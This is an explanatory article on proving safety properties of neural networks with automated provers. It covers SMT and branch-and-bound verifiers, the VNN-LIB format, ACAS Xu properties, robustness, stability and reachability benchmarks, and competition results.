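# Proving safety properties of neural networks with automated provers, and the part played by expert review

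## What it means to prove something about a neural network

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, which uses mathematical proof to establish how hardware and software behave. Researchers usually try to prove that a trained network's output stays within set limits for every input in some range. For instance, a collision-avoidance network on an aircraft should never report that the way is clear when another aircraft is close and heading towards it. Even if engineers find no fault in millions of simulated encounters, the network may still fail in the next one. A proof covers every encounter in the stated range, including those that nobody thought to simulate. Researchers have built programs that automatically find either such a proof or an input that breaks the requirement.

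### A network as a function

Training adjusts a network's weights. After training, the weights are fixed and the network is an ordinary mathematical function. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, writes it as f: ℝⁿ → ℝᵐ, which turns a list of n numbers into a list of m numbers. For an image classifier, the inputs are pixel brightnesses and the outputs are scores, one for each class. The network's answer is the class with the highest score.

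Much of the work on verification concerns ReLU (rectified linear unit) networks. Each hidden neuron in such a network computes a weighted sum z of the values in the previous layer, plus a constant, and outputs max(0, z). *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) writes this for a whole layer as Vᵢ = ReLU(WᵢVᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ), where Vᵢ lists the layer's values, Wᵢ holds its weights and Bᵢ its constants. Depending on the input, a neuron is in one of two phases. It is active when z is at least 0 and outputs z, and it is inactive when z is below 0 and outputs 0.

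If every neuron's phase is fixed, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so it is linear on the part of the input space where those phases hold. The whole function is therefore piecewise linear. A network with k ReLU neurons has 2ᵏ conceivable combinations of phases, and most of the difficulty of verification comes from that number.

A toy network with two inputs and two hidden neurons already poses the problem. Its inputs x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1, and it computes:

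- z1 = x1 + x2
- z2 = x1 − x2
- y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2)

The requirement is that y never exceeds 2.5. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5, both neurons are active, with z1 = 1.5 and z2 = 0.5, and y is 2. At x1 = −0.5 and x2 = 1, the second neuron is inactive because z2 is −1.5, and y is 0.5. The largest value of y anywhere in the square of permitted inputs is 2, so the requirement holds with 0.5 to spare. A program that receives only the weights and the limit has to prove that the requirement holds. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) explains its methods using a very similar network, with inputs from −2 to 2 and an output that must stay above −5.

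### Properties and counterexamples

A property is a precise claim of the form "for all x in X, f(x) lies in Y", where X is a region of inputs and Y is a set of permitted outputs. For the toy network, X is the square and Y is every number up to 2.5. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) call the condition that defines X the pre-condition and the one that defines Y the post-condition in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, a history of the field's yearly contest. Their first example is local robustness in image classification, where X contains every image in which no pixel differs from a given photograph by more than a small amount ε, and Y contains every list of scores in which the original class still comes first.

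The words "for all" are what make this hard. Even the toy square contains infinitely many points, and no program can go through them one by one. Verifiers therefore turn the claim round. The property is false exactly when some x in X gives an f(x) outside Y, and such an x is a counterexample. The verifier collects every condition that a counterexample would have to meet and tries to determine whether any numbers meet them all. For the toy network the conditions are:

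- −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2
- a1 = max(0, z1) and a2 = max(0, z2)
- y = a1 + a2
- y > 2.5

If some choice of values for the seven variables satisfies the whole list, its x1 and x2 are a counterexample. If no choice does, the property holds at every point of the square. Bunel and colleagues stress that the second outcome is demanding, since the verifier must show that counterexamples cannot exist, and failing to find one is not enough.

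Every condition on the list except the two with "max" is a linear equation or inequality. Linear programming, a standard technique, handles large systems of those efficiently, but the "max" conditions make the problem NP-hard. In practice, this means that every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the worst case.

The verifier's answers take their names from logic. SAT, short for "satisfiable", means that a counterexample exists, so the property is false. UNSAT, which is easy to misread as a failure, means that no counterexample exists, so the property is proved.

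A SAT answer is easy to check because the verifier supplies an input, and anyone can run the network on it and look at the output, though rounding errors can make borderline cases unclear. An UNSAT answer comes with no such input, so a sceptic has to trust the verifier or ask for a certificate, a record of the reasoning that a separate program can check.

### How proof differs from testing

Testing can find a counterexample, but it cannot by itself establish UNSAT, meaning that no counterexample exists. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said of software in general that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs".

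In an early experiment, described in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella (2010) trained a small network to predict the position of a robot arm's tip along one axis from the angles of the arm's six joints. The tip lay within 0.35 m of the centre of the workspace in all 141 training examples, and they required the network never to predict a position outside that range. The network was accurate by ordinary standards. When they repeatedly trained it with one example left out and tested it on that example, the typical error was 2.4 cm and the largest was 12.3 cm.

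Their verifier nevertheless found joint angles for which the network's prediction lay more than 0.55 m from the centre. The tightest limit they could prove was 0.575 m, about 64% wider than the one they wanted. At one input the tool flagged as a weak spot, the network predicted 0.484 m where a simulator of the arm gave 0.17 m. The safety requirement concerned the worst error over all inputs, and the average error on sampled inputs had been a poor guide to it.

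More tests do not amount to a proof. Evaluating the toy network on a grid of points 0.01 apart would take 40,401 runs and never give a value above 2, but a proof would also have to cover the points in between. With only two inputs, a person could probably supply that argument. A 28-by-28-pixel image, however, has 784 inputs, and trying just two brightness levels for each pixel would take 2⁷⁸⁴ runs, a number with 237 digits. Random sampling gives at best a probabilistic guarantee. Adversarial attacks, programs that search specifically for bad inputs, find many counterexamples that random sampling would miss, but as Brix and colleagues note, a failed attack does not show that the property holds.

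A proof covers only the inputs in X. At x1 = 2 and x2 = 0, the toy network outputs 4. This does not contradict the theorem, because the point lies outside the square, but the theorem would be little help to anyone whose real inputs went that far outside it.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if it always reaches an answer, given enough time. Soundness on its own is cheap, since a program that answered "unknown" to every query would have it. A more useful sound but incomplete tool might establish that y is at most 4 in the toy network. That is true, but it leaves the limit of 2.5 undecided, and a complete verifier would have to go on and settle it. A testing program that reported "safe" whenever its attacks failed would be unsound. (Usage varies a little: Bunel and colleagues apply "unsound" to any method that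 can only show false properties to be false.)

Some verifiers aim to be both sound and complete. One is PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA List. Its developers state in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) that its computed limits always enclose the network's true outputs, and that for ReLU networks it always returns true or false given enough time. That can take longer than anyone is prepared to wait, so in practice a complete verifier often stops without an answer. The competition's scoring treats this as a minor failing, since a correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

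### Automated provers and interactive theorem provers

An automated prover takes a query, which consists of one network and one property, and works without human help until it answers or runs out of time. Many of these programs descend from satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers. Ehlers describes an SMT solver as a SAT solver, which handles formulas built from true-or-false variables, combined with specialised procedures for other kinds of mathematics, such as linear arithmetic. This division suits ReLU networks well because each neuron's phase is a true-or-false choice, and once the solver has made all the choices, only linear arithmetic remains.

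Other automated provers are specialised verifiers, written specifically for neural networks. α,β-CROWN, from a team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, computes limits on the neurons' values layer by layer on graphics processors and splits the query into cases when those limits are too loose. The families of provers overlap, since NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, is a specialised verifier that uses the architecture of an SMT solver.

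With an interactive theorem prover, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, a person or, increasingly, an AI system writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof, and a small core program checks each step. This takes much more work than submitting a query to an automated prover, but the theorem can concern nearly anything that mathematics can express, such as every network of a certain type or the motion of an aircraft that a network steers.

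No prover of either kind can determine whether X covers the situations that matter or whether Y excludes the dangerous outputs. People have to judge both, as well as whether the formal text means what its author intended.

### Early work and the shared formats

Bunel and colleagues credit the first verification method to Zakrzewski, who in 2001 treated simple networks with one hidden layer. In 2010 Pulina and Tacchella believed they were the first to formally verify a function learned from data, using a robot-arm network with three hidden neurons. Two projects made it possible to verify larger networks in 2017 by using the fact that ReLU networks are piecewise linear. Ehlers built Planet, which combined a SAT solver with linear programming, and tested it on a predictor of vehicle collisions and a digit recogniser with 1,341 nodes. Katz and colleagues built Reluplex, an SMT solver that treats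 ReLU as a basic operation of its arithmetic. They used it to prove several properties of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons, from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The yearly competition, VNN-COMP, began in 2020 as a friendly event with no winner, in which eight teams ran their tools on their own hardware. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that eleven teams submitted tools to that year's event, held in Lisbon in July.

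A fair comparison needs common files, and in 2021 the competition settled on two formats. ONNX, short for Open Neural Network Exchange, holds the network. It is a general-purpose format with a common set of operators, which engineers also use to move models between software frameworks. VNN-LIB holds the property, in a syntax based on that of SMT solvers. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, so whoever writes it must first negate the property by hand, as Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, point out. For the toy network, the core of the file in the current notation is three lines:

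```
(assert (and (<= -1.0 X[0]) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= -1.0 X[1]) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (> Y[0] 2.5))
```

X[0] and X[1] are the two inputs and Y[0] is the output. The weights are in a separate ONNX file, so the verifier needs both files. They are kept apart so that the verifier can work on the same ONNX file that engineers deploy, because translating the network into logical formulas might introduce differences.

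*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists the faults of the first version of the VNN-LIB standard. It had no formal grammar, so different tools accepted incompatible variants. A file could refer to only one network, and it could not specify whether its numbers were real numbers or the rounded ones that computers use. The standard also did not define which mathematical problem a file represented, so nobody could prove that a verifier solved the right problem.

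Version 2.0, which Daggitt announced in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (2025), fixes all of these problems in the specification, and its developers have written its definitions in Agda, an interactive theorem prover. Every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition was provided in the new version, although the tools reverted to the old one when they encountered constructs they did not support.

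The ONNX half of the query is still defined only informally. When Cordeiro and colleagues looked up convolution, a basic operation of image networks, they found a one-sentence description and no mathematical definition. A working group has been preparing a precise account of part of ONNX since 2024 but had not announced a release date as of 2026. Roy and colleagues define VNN-LIB relative to whatever meaning a particular version of ONNX has, which makes the dependence explicit but does not supply the missing definition.

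## Which properties have been proved

Researchers have proved seven broad kinds of properties, ranging from an image keeping its label when its pixels are slightly altered to a controller never steering a vehicle into an obstacle. These properties differ in how much of the input space X takes up and in what the theorem describes besides the network. Many theorems also describe an image generator or a model of an aircraft's motion.

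### Local robustness of image classifiers

Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, call local robustness perhaps the most studied property of all. For an image x₀ that the network puts in class c, it is:

- for all x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, and for every other class i: fᵢ(x) < f_c(x)

Here ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change in any single pixel value, so X is a small box around the image. Researchers use boxes around known images because nobody can write a formula for "every picture of a pedestrian".

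Kouvaros and colleagues tested an obstacle classifier built by Boeing. The network has roughly 100,000 neurons and takes images of 255 by 255 pixels in three colour channels, or 195,075 inputs. It labels an object as a vehicle or a person if the score is high enough, and otherwise reports a novel object. The researchers picked 20 correctly classified images and ran their verifier, Venus, with a limit of two hours per query. Venus turns each query into a mixed-integer linear program, a system of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

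With ε = 0.0001, Venus proved robustness for all 20 images. With ε = 0.001, it proved 6, found counterexamples for 2 and ran out of time on 12. With ε = 0.01, it proved none and found 10 counterexamples, including a vehicle that the network reported as a novel object. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the two smaller values of ε are less than one brightness step of an ordinary digital image (1/255, or about 0.004).

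Verifiers now handle larger classifiers. Kaulen and colleagues report that the winning tool in the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN, proved 100 of 200 queries about two networks that classify images from the CIFAR-100 collection, and found counterexamples to 29. The networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and 3,072 inputs. The team that proposed the benchmark had removed the images that a simple method could verify, so these shares do not measure how robust the networks are. The largest classifier in the contest, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. α,β-CROWN proved 17 of its 18 queries and refuted the other, although some of the queries allowed only a single pixel to change.

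High accuracy does not imply robustness. The same competition included three road-sign classifiers, the best of which classified 96% of German test signs correctly. α,β-CROWN refuted 43 of the 45 robustness queries about these classifiers and proved none.

A proof of local robustness shows that every image in the box gets the same label, but that label may be wrong. Boeing's classifier had an overall error rate of 30%, so it was important to start from correctly classified images. The proof also doesn't apply outside the box, and a picture of the same vehicle taken a second later will usually differ from the first by far more than ε.

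The property also applies to other inputs, for which a counterexample is not necessarily a fault. Kouvaros and colleagues also examined a Boeing network that decides whether an aircraft should abandon a landing. Its 8 inputs are the position, heading and speed of the aircraft and of another vehicle, and its output is the probability of a collision. It has two hidden layers of 128 neurons. Near a recorded collision the output should stay at or above 0.75, and near a recorded safe approach it should stay at or below 0.75. Venus does not support the network's last step, an S-shaped function called a sigmoid, so they applied the threshold to the sigmoid's input instead. The output is at least 0.75 exactly when that input is at least ln 3, or about 1.10.

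All 50 safe cases were robust up to ε = 1.5. Among the 50 collision cases, the number with counterexamples rose from 2 at ε = 0.05 to 5 at ε = 1.5. Kouvaros and colleagues suspect that a large change can turn a collision course into a harmless one, in which case the network correctly lets the landing continue and the property is too strict. When they varied one input at a time with ε = 1, the other vehicle's speed produced 3 counterexamples and each of the other inputs produced 1.

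### Rules over physical quantities: ACAS Xu

When a network's inputs are physical quantities, engineers can write rules that cover a region of situations without starting from any recorded example. The ACAS Xu networks are the standard case. The original design for this collision-avoidance system chose its advice from a very large lookup table, and its developers trained networks to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the space. They trained 45 of them, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ, the time in seconds until the two aircraft are no longer separated vertically. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons and five inputs:

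- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder) in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own
- v_own and v_int, the two speeds in feet per second

The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (COC, meaning no turn is needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

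Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Property 3 concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching, and it requires the network not to report that the way is clear:

- if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then COC does not have the lowest score

Property 8 concerns one network, used when τ is 100 seconds and the previous advisory was weak left. With that much vertical separation, the network should either continue the weak left turn or report that the way is clear:

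- if 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1, 600 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200 and 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200, then COC or weak left has the lowest score

These are the results that Katz and colleagues obtained in 2017 with Reluplex:

| Property | Situation and required output | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: COC score at most 1500 | Proved on 41 networks, timeout on 4 |
| 2 | Distant, much slower intruder: COC never has the worst score | Proved on 1, violated on 35 |
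| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: not COC | Proved on 42 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away but slower: not COC | Proved on 42 |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | Proved on 1 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: COC | Proved on 1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Timeout on 1 |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after a weak left: COC or weak left | Violated on 1 |
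| 9 | Intruder nearby after a weak right: strong left | Proved on 1 |
| 10 | Intruder far away: COC | Proved on 1 |

Reluplex found that property 8 was violated at an input where the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown a discrepancy of this kind, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 violations of property 2, the other violated property, turned out to be acceptable behaviour, so the error was in the property. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so if the aircraft was already turning, COC can get the worst score even when the intruder is far away.

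The competition still uses the ten properties but now checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, for a total of 186 queries. In 2025, three tools settled every query within a limit of about two minutes per query, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The settled queries included property 7, which Reluplex had failed to settle.

Even within this set, proofs vary widely in how much they cover. Property 7 applies to the network's entire input range. Property 3 applies to a region that is about one part in 40 million of that range by volume. That region may well be important, but a proof of property 3 does not cover an intruder 2,000 feet away. Each of the ten properties also concerns a single run of a network, whereas a collision depends on many advisories in a row and on how the aircraft responds to them.

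### Monotonicity and output limits

A network is monotone if a larger input never gives a smaller output:

- for all x and x′ in X with x ≤ x′: f(x) ≤ f(x′)

The toy network from the previous section, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), is monotone in x1, since raising x1 never lowers either term. It is not monotone in x2, since moving x2 from −1 to 0 with x1 = 0 lowers y from 1 to 0.

Output limits take the form "for all x in [a, b], f(x) lies in [l, u]", usually with many pairs of intervals. Output limits and monotonicity both occur in NN4Sys, a benchmark of networks used inside computer systems. One type, a learned index, predicts where a database keeps a record, and a proved limit on its error determines how far from the predicted place the system may have to search. Other NN4Sys networks estimate how many records a database query will match, or choose the quality of a video stream, and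 they should be monotone as well as accurate. A maintenance network from Collins Aerospace also has monotonicity requirements. The NN4Sys networks have between 33,000 and 37 million parameters and up to 308 inputs. In 2025 α,β-CROWN proved all 194 verification queries in the benchmark, while the next best tool proved 120.

Monotonicity is no evidence of accuracy, since a network that always gives the same answer is also monotone. The NN4Sys proofs also concern networks that differ slightly from the original designs. A real learned index uses a tree of networks, where the first network selects the next one to run. Verifiers could not easily handle that selection, so NN4Sys uses a single larger network trained to replace the tree.

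Power grids supply another example. Grid operators solve an optimisation problem, AC optimal power flow, to decide how much each generator should produce, and a trained network can predict the solution much faster. Its prediction may break physical or engineering limits, however. The benchmark ml4acopf checks four kinds: whether the power flowing into and out of each node balances, whether any line carries too much, and whether generators and voltages stay within their ranges. If v(d, f(d)) is the size of the violation when the demand is d, the property is:

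- for all d close to a known demand profile d₀: v(d, f(d)) ≤ t

Computing v requires sines and cosines, which the first version of VNN-LIB could not express, so the benchmark's creators added the calculation to the network as extra layers. This made the property a simple limit on an output. The resulting networks have 4,000 to 680,000 parameters and 22 to 402 inputs. α,β-CROWN proved 58 of 69 queries and refuted 5. A proof means that the prediction breaks the limits by no more than t. The creators adjusted t and the range of d according to whether a simple attack could find a counterexample, rather than taking t from an engineering standard.

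### Realistic changes: generative models and camera motion

Changing every pixel independently by up to ε gives images that no camera would produce, and it leaves out ordinary changes such as a tilted object, which alter many pixels by a large amount. One remedy is to describe the change with a generative model G, a second network that takes an image x₀ and a short list of numbers z and produces an altered image. The property then concerns the two networks joined together:

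- for all z in Z: the classifier gives G(x₀, z) the class c

In a benchmark from the team behind the verifier Marabou, G shears, or slants, images of handwritten digits. The joined networks have 342,000 to 855,000 parameters and 792 inputs. α,β-CROWN proved 65 of the 72 queries and refuted the other 7. Each proof covers only the images that G produces for z in Z. If G imitates shearing badly, those images may not include a digit that someone actually wrote at a slant, and the proof would not apply to that digit.

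A generator can also make a query much smaller. One benchmark concerns a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. It puts a generator in front of the controller, and the joined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that represent all other variation in the scene. Every tool that entered could handle the joined network, and all but one settled all 60 queries, with 59 proofs and 1 counterexample. The proofs apply to generated pictures of a taxiway, so somebody has to argue separately that real pictures resemble them.

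MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, defines X without a generator. It uses a dense three-dimensional scan of each room to compute what the camera would see as it moved. The lowest and highest values of each pixel over the whole movement define X. This box contains every view along the movement, but also many combinations of pixel values that no camera position would give, so the proved statement is stronger than it needs to be. The networks have 466,000 to 7.4 million parameters and 5,376 inputs, and they sort objects into 20 classes. α,β-CROWN proved 94 of 100 queries and refuted 5. The movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards, or a turn of 0.00025 degrees, so a robot driving around a room leaves such a region almost at once.

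### Fairness and the equivalence of two networks

Some requirements cannot be checked by looking at one run of a network. Whether a lending model discriminates by sex depends on what it would have decided for the same applicant with a different entry in one field. Researchers call such requirements hyperproperties, or hypersafety properties, and monotonicity is one of them. Fairness and equivalence can be written as:

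- fairness: for all x and x′ that differ only in a protected attribute, f(x) and f(x′) give the same decision
- equivalence: for all x in X, |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε, where g is a second network

Equivalence matters when engineers replace a network with a smaller one. Suppose they replace the toy network with g(x) = ReLU(2·x1), which has one neuron instead of two. The two networks agree wherever |x1| ≥ |x2|. Elsewhere they differ by |x2| − |x1|, which reaches 1 at x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, so they are equivalent for ε = 1 but not for any smaller ε.

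To pose such a query, the user places both networks side by side, gives each its own inputs, and adds conditions that link the two sets of inputs and outputs. Katz and colleagues did this in 2017 for what they called global robustness:

- for all x and x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ, and for every output a: |f_a(x) − f_a(x′)| ≤ ε

Global robustness covers all inputs at once, so it is much stronger than local robustness. It is also harder to prove, because the query contains two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLU neurons, and the inputs are not confined to a small box that would limit which neurons can be active or inactive. For an ACAS Xu network, the query would have 600 neurons and 10 inputs. Katz and colleagues could prove global robustness only for small networks.

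There is less evidence for this class than for the others. None of the 25 benchmarks scored in the 2025 competition concerned fairness or the equivalence of two networks. The old VNN-LIB format was an obstacle because it allowed only one network, so anyone comparing two had to merge them into a single file first. Ladner and colleagues note that the format also could not express several runs of one network. Industry has some interest in the subject. A tutorial at Airbus, *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, applies abstract interpretation, which computes with sets of values instead of single values, to networks that estimate an aircraft's braking distance.

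A fairness proof of this kind shows only that changing the protected attribute alone never changes the decision. The model can still rely on a postcode or an occupation that is closely related to the attribute.

### Stability and invariance of controlled systems

A network that flies a drone runs many times a second, and each output affects the next input. To prove something about the drone's flight, researchers need a model of its motion. Let s be the state of the system (for a drone, its position, tilt and speeds), and let s⁺ be the state one step later, after the network has chosen a command and the drone has responded.

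A Lyapunov function, named after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, assigns each state a number V(s). It is 0 at the target state and positive everywhere else, and it falls at every step:

- V(s⁺) < V(s) for every s in the region other than the target

V works like height in a bowl. If every step leads downhill, the system ends up at the bottom, and there is no need to simulate its path. For example, suppose a system's state is a single number s, which the controller halves at each step. Then V(s) = |s| works, and a ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s). Where V is between 0.1 and 1, each step lowers it by at least 0.05, so V must drop below 0.1 within 18 steps.

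To turn this into an ordinary query, researchers join the controller, the model of motion and V into one network, with s as input and two outputs, V(s) and V(s⁺) − V(s). A counterexample is a state that meets both of these conditions:

- c₁ < V(s) < c₂
- V(s⁺) − V(s) ≥ 0

The first condition selects a ring around the target. LSNC-ReLU, a benchmark in the 2025 competition, contains queries of this form with randomly chosen rings for a drone that moves in a vertical plane. The joined network has only 275 parameters and 6 inputs. α,β-CROWN, whose developers proposed the benchmark, was the only tool with results on it. It proved 68 of the 80 queries and refuted the other 12.

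A safety certificate has a more modest aim, which is to show that the system never enters a forbidden state, whether or not it settles down. It consists of a function B that marks out a set of states, those with B(s) ≤ 0, and two claims about that set:

- if B(s) ≤ 0, then s meets the safety constraint
- if B(s) ≤ 0, then B(s⁺) ≤ 0

The second claim, forward invariance, is that a system in the set now will still be in it one step later, and therefore at every later step. Together, the two claims guarantee safety for an unlimited time, although the verifier considers only one step. The cersyve benchmark contains certificates for common control tasks with two to six state variables. Each certificate is again joined with the controller and the model of motion into a single network, here with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. X is the entire bounded state space, whereas most benchmarks use small regions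 around samples. Of the 12 queries, α,β-CROWN proved 6 and refuted 6.

Both kinds of proof depend on the model of motion. In LSNC-ReLU, that model is a small network trained to approximate the drone's equations, so that the whole query contains only ReLU neurons. The theorem holds exactly for the approximation but doesn't cover the difference between the approximation and a real drone. Certificates have a further weakness, because a function B that is positive everywhere satisfies both claims but marks out an empty set. A certificate proof is therefore useful only if somebody also checks that the set contains the states in which the system will start.

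### Reachability over time

Finding a suitable V or B can be difficult. The alternative is to follow the system forwards from a set of starting states S₀ and prove a statement about a limited period T:

- for every starting state in S₀ and every time t from 0 to T, the state s(t) is outside the unsafe set

Some versions of the property require the system to reach a goal set. The tool computes a set that contains every possible state and passes it through the network to get a set that contains every possible command. It then works out where those commands could take the system by the next control step, and repeats. Each set is slightly too large, and the excess carries over into the next. Over many steps the set of states can grow until it overlaps the unsafe region, even though the real system never goes there.

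ARCH-COMP, a competition that does not rank its entrants, has a category for such systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the category's eighth edition, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. In the adaptive cruise control benchmark, a car controlled by a network with five layers of 20 neurons follows another car that suddenly brakes. The distance between them must stay above 10 plus 1.4 times the follower's speed for five seconds, during which the network runs 50 times. All four tools proved that it does, the slowest in about three seconds.

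Other results were more mixed:

- **Quadrotor.** This drone has 12 state variables and a controller with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, and it must rise to a set height and stay there. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach, an extension of α,β-CROWN, split the starting set into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove it only after shrinking the range of each uncertain starting variable to a hundredth.
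- **Airplane.** Three tools found a flight that leaves the permitted range, so the controller is unsafe.
- **Robot navigation.** Two controllers of the same size must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. CORA needed 412 seconds for the one trained in the standard way and 2 seconds for one trained on sets of states, a method meant to make networks more robust.
- **Spacecraft docking.** No tool solved it. The speed limit depends on the distance to the other craft through a nonlinear formula, and CORA's enclosure grew out of control although its simulated runs looked stable.
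- **Cart and pole.** No tool proved that the controller balances the pole from the full starting set. CORA managed it with each starting range cut to 40%.

No controller in the competition had more than 1,000 neurons or 12 inputs, and the solved benchmarks were essentially the same as in 2025.

The verification result can depend on how the system is modeled. In the single-pendulum benchmark, the controller measures the state every 0.05 seconds and holds its command between measurements. Three tools proved that this controller meets its goal. The fourth, immrax, can only model a controller that reacts continuously. Under that assumption, the pendulum doesn't reach the safe range in time, so immrax correctly reported a violation.

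A benchmark based on a vertical collision-avoidance system shows a similar problem. The requirement covers every acceleration the pilot might choose in response to an advisory, but the tools used a fixed rule, either always the middle choice or always the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. With the middle choice, they proved safety for two of the four initial climb rates and found violations for the other two. With the choice that brings the aircraft closer, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety for only one of the four. Even that proof does not establish the requirement, because the choice that looks worst at one step can lead to better advisories later.

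Bak and Tran (2022) applied this kind of analysis to ACAS Xu itself in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asking whether an aircraft that follows the networks' advice avoids collisions. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favour the system. They worked backwards from every collision state, meaning one in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. They divided these states into small cells and, for each cell, computed the exact set of states one second earlier, which is possible because the motion is linear while the turn command stays fixed. They rounded the states in that set to a grid, ran the networks on the grid points, and kept the points where the networks would have issued that command. They then repeated the process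 from those points to go back another second.

If no earlier states remain for any cell, the rounded system is safe. If the path leads back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, an ordinary encounter can end in a collision. Bak and Tran made the grid finer until the collisions they found also occurred in the original, unrounded system. The networks thus let aircraft collide even under ideal conditions, although most of the queries about the ten properties had ended in proofs. Those properties were sensible requirements, but even together they did not guarantee collision avoidance. With tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, the method could prove the rounded system safe.

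### Coverage and size

A local property covers only the small neighbourhoods that somebody chose to test. Rules over physical quantities and queries about stability or invariance can cover a whole operating region, largely because the networks have few inputs: five in ACAS Xu, and no more than six in LSNC-ReLU and cersyve. In the table, "bound propagation with branch and bound" is the method that α,β-CROWN uses.

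| Class | Typical size | Inputs | Usual method | What one proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | 2.5 to 138 million parameters | 3,072 to 150,528 | Bound propagation with branch and bound | A small box around one image |
| Rules over physical quantities | 300 neurons | 5 | SMT solving at first, now mostly branch and bound | A chosen region, up to the whole input range |
| Monotonicity and output limits | 4,000 to 37 million parameters | 1 to 402 | Bound propagation with branch and bound | Chosen intervals, or inputs near a known one |
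| Realistic changes | 203,000 to 7.4 million parameters | 4 to 5,376 | Bound propagation with branch and bound | Changes that the generator or scan describes |
| Fairness and equivalence | Small networks, counted twice | Up to twice the original number | SMT solving on joined copies, abstract interpretation | All pairs of inputs in a region |
| Stability and invariance | 275 to 4,000 parameters | 2 to 6 | Bound propagation with branch and bound | A region of states, for unlimited time |
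| Reachability | Up to 1,000 neurons | Up to 12 | Enclosing all states step by step | One starting set, for a limited time |

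## How an SMT solver decides a query

SMT solving produced the first ACAS Xu proofs, and current verifiers such as Marabou, NeuralSAT and Picid still build on it.

### From a network to a list of constraints

The conditions for a counterexample in the toy network are already linear, except for a1 = max(0, z1) and a2 = max(0, z2). Here z is the value that enters a neuron and a is the value that leaves it. The solver turns each of these two conditions into a choice:

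- either the neuron is active, with z ≥ 0 and a = z
- or it is inactive, with z ≤ 0 and a = 0

Both options allow z = 0, which is harmless because they give the same output there. The condition y > 2.5 becomes y ≥ 2.5 because the basic linear method works with "at least" and "at most" constraints. This does not affect the proof, because if y cannot reach 2.5, it cannot exceed it.

General SMT solvers accept the choice as an if-then-else expression. For the first neuron it reads:

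```
(assert (= a1 (ite (>= z1 0) z1 0)))
```

### One linear problem for each combination of phases

The toy network has four combinations of phases, and each leaves a purely linear problem:

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output y | Largest y in the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 2·x1 | 2 |
| Active | Inactive | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| Inactive | Active | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | 0 |

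No combination lets y reach 2.5, so the answer is UNSAT and the property holds.

An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so a solver that checks every combination of neuron states faces up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) linear problems. Katz and colleagues observed that this worst case also occurs in practice when a general solver treats each neuron as a plain either/or choice, so the approach works only for very small networks.

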